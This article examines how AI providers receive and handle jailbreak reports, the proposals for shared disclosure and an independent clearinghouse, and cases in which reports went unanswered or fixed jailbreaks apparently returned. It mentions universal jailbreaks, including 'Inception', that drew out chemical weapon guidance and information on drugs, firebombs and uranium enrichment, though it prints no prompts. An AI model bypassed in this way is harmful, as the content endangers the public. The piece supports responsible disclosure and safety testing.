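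Companies have reasons not to want reports of jailbreaks. A company that grades its own failures has a reason to grade them low, because it may advertise that its models withstood outside testing. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a model's risks could help people who later sue the company for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may be why some reports go unanswered, though they have no direct evidence of this at any particular company. Understaffed safety teams would also explain the lack of replies.

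Strict terms can also drive researchers away. Some publish their jailbreaks on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential participant in OpenAI's biology bounty, with relevant interests, who thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". Anthropic has written that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### Proposals for shared reporting

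Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to make four changes immediately. NDAs should keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected providers at any time. Each company should publish its rules for judging severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Companies should routinely share data on jailbreaks and how to stop them.

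Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse to which a researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, score the finding on a common scale, notify every affected provider and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline. After the embargo, it would credit the researcher, pay them with money from the providers, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the repairs took.

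Such a clearinghouse would remove the conflict of interest that arises when providers grade their own flaws, and it could score a technique across all providers. It would also hold working jailbreaks for every leading model, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. And a provider that ignores emails from researchers could ignore a clearinghouse too, unless a law or its customers required it to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both know the present system as testers. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Better reporting channels would benefit their work, so they have an interest in the outcome.

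Parts of this system already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025, a progress update from February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting from May 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreement covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ask the Forum to publish how much its members use it. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. A researcher can use it without signing an agreement with a provider, but CERT/CC can't force providers to take part.

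### Unanswered reports

SpaceXAI's bounty rules exclude problems with models and refer researchers to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on making a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

A more recent complaint concerns Anthropic, which does have reporting channels. Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) described a set of jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major models. CERT/CC had credited him with the "Inception" jailbreak in 2025, though its note spells his name differently. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, says that two of his seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude, and that he had reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he tried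 Inception again with the same prompts and found that it still worked. He says the company did not answer his messages about it.

This is one researcher's account, and it doesn't establish what went wrong. Anthropic may have blocked the prompts on its existing models, then released a newer one on which they worked again. "Resolved" may also have meant only that the company had finished dealing with the report. The open channel that Anthropic created after the Fable 5 suspension covers only cyberattacks, so Kuszmar's jailbreaks, which produced information about drugs, firebombs and uranium enrichment, would not qualify.

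A software company can keep a test for each flaw it has fixed and run it before every release, so that old flaws don't return unnoticed. Providers could do the same with reported jailbreaks by sending the original prompts and some close variants to each new model many times, because a model that refuses a prompt once may comply on another try. If a clearinghouse held the prompts, it could run these tests itself and mark a jailbreak as "resolved" for a particular model on a particular date.
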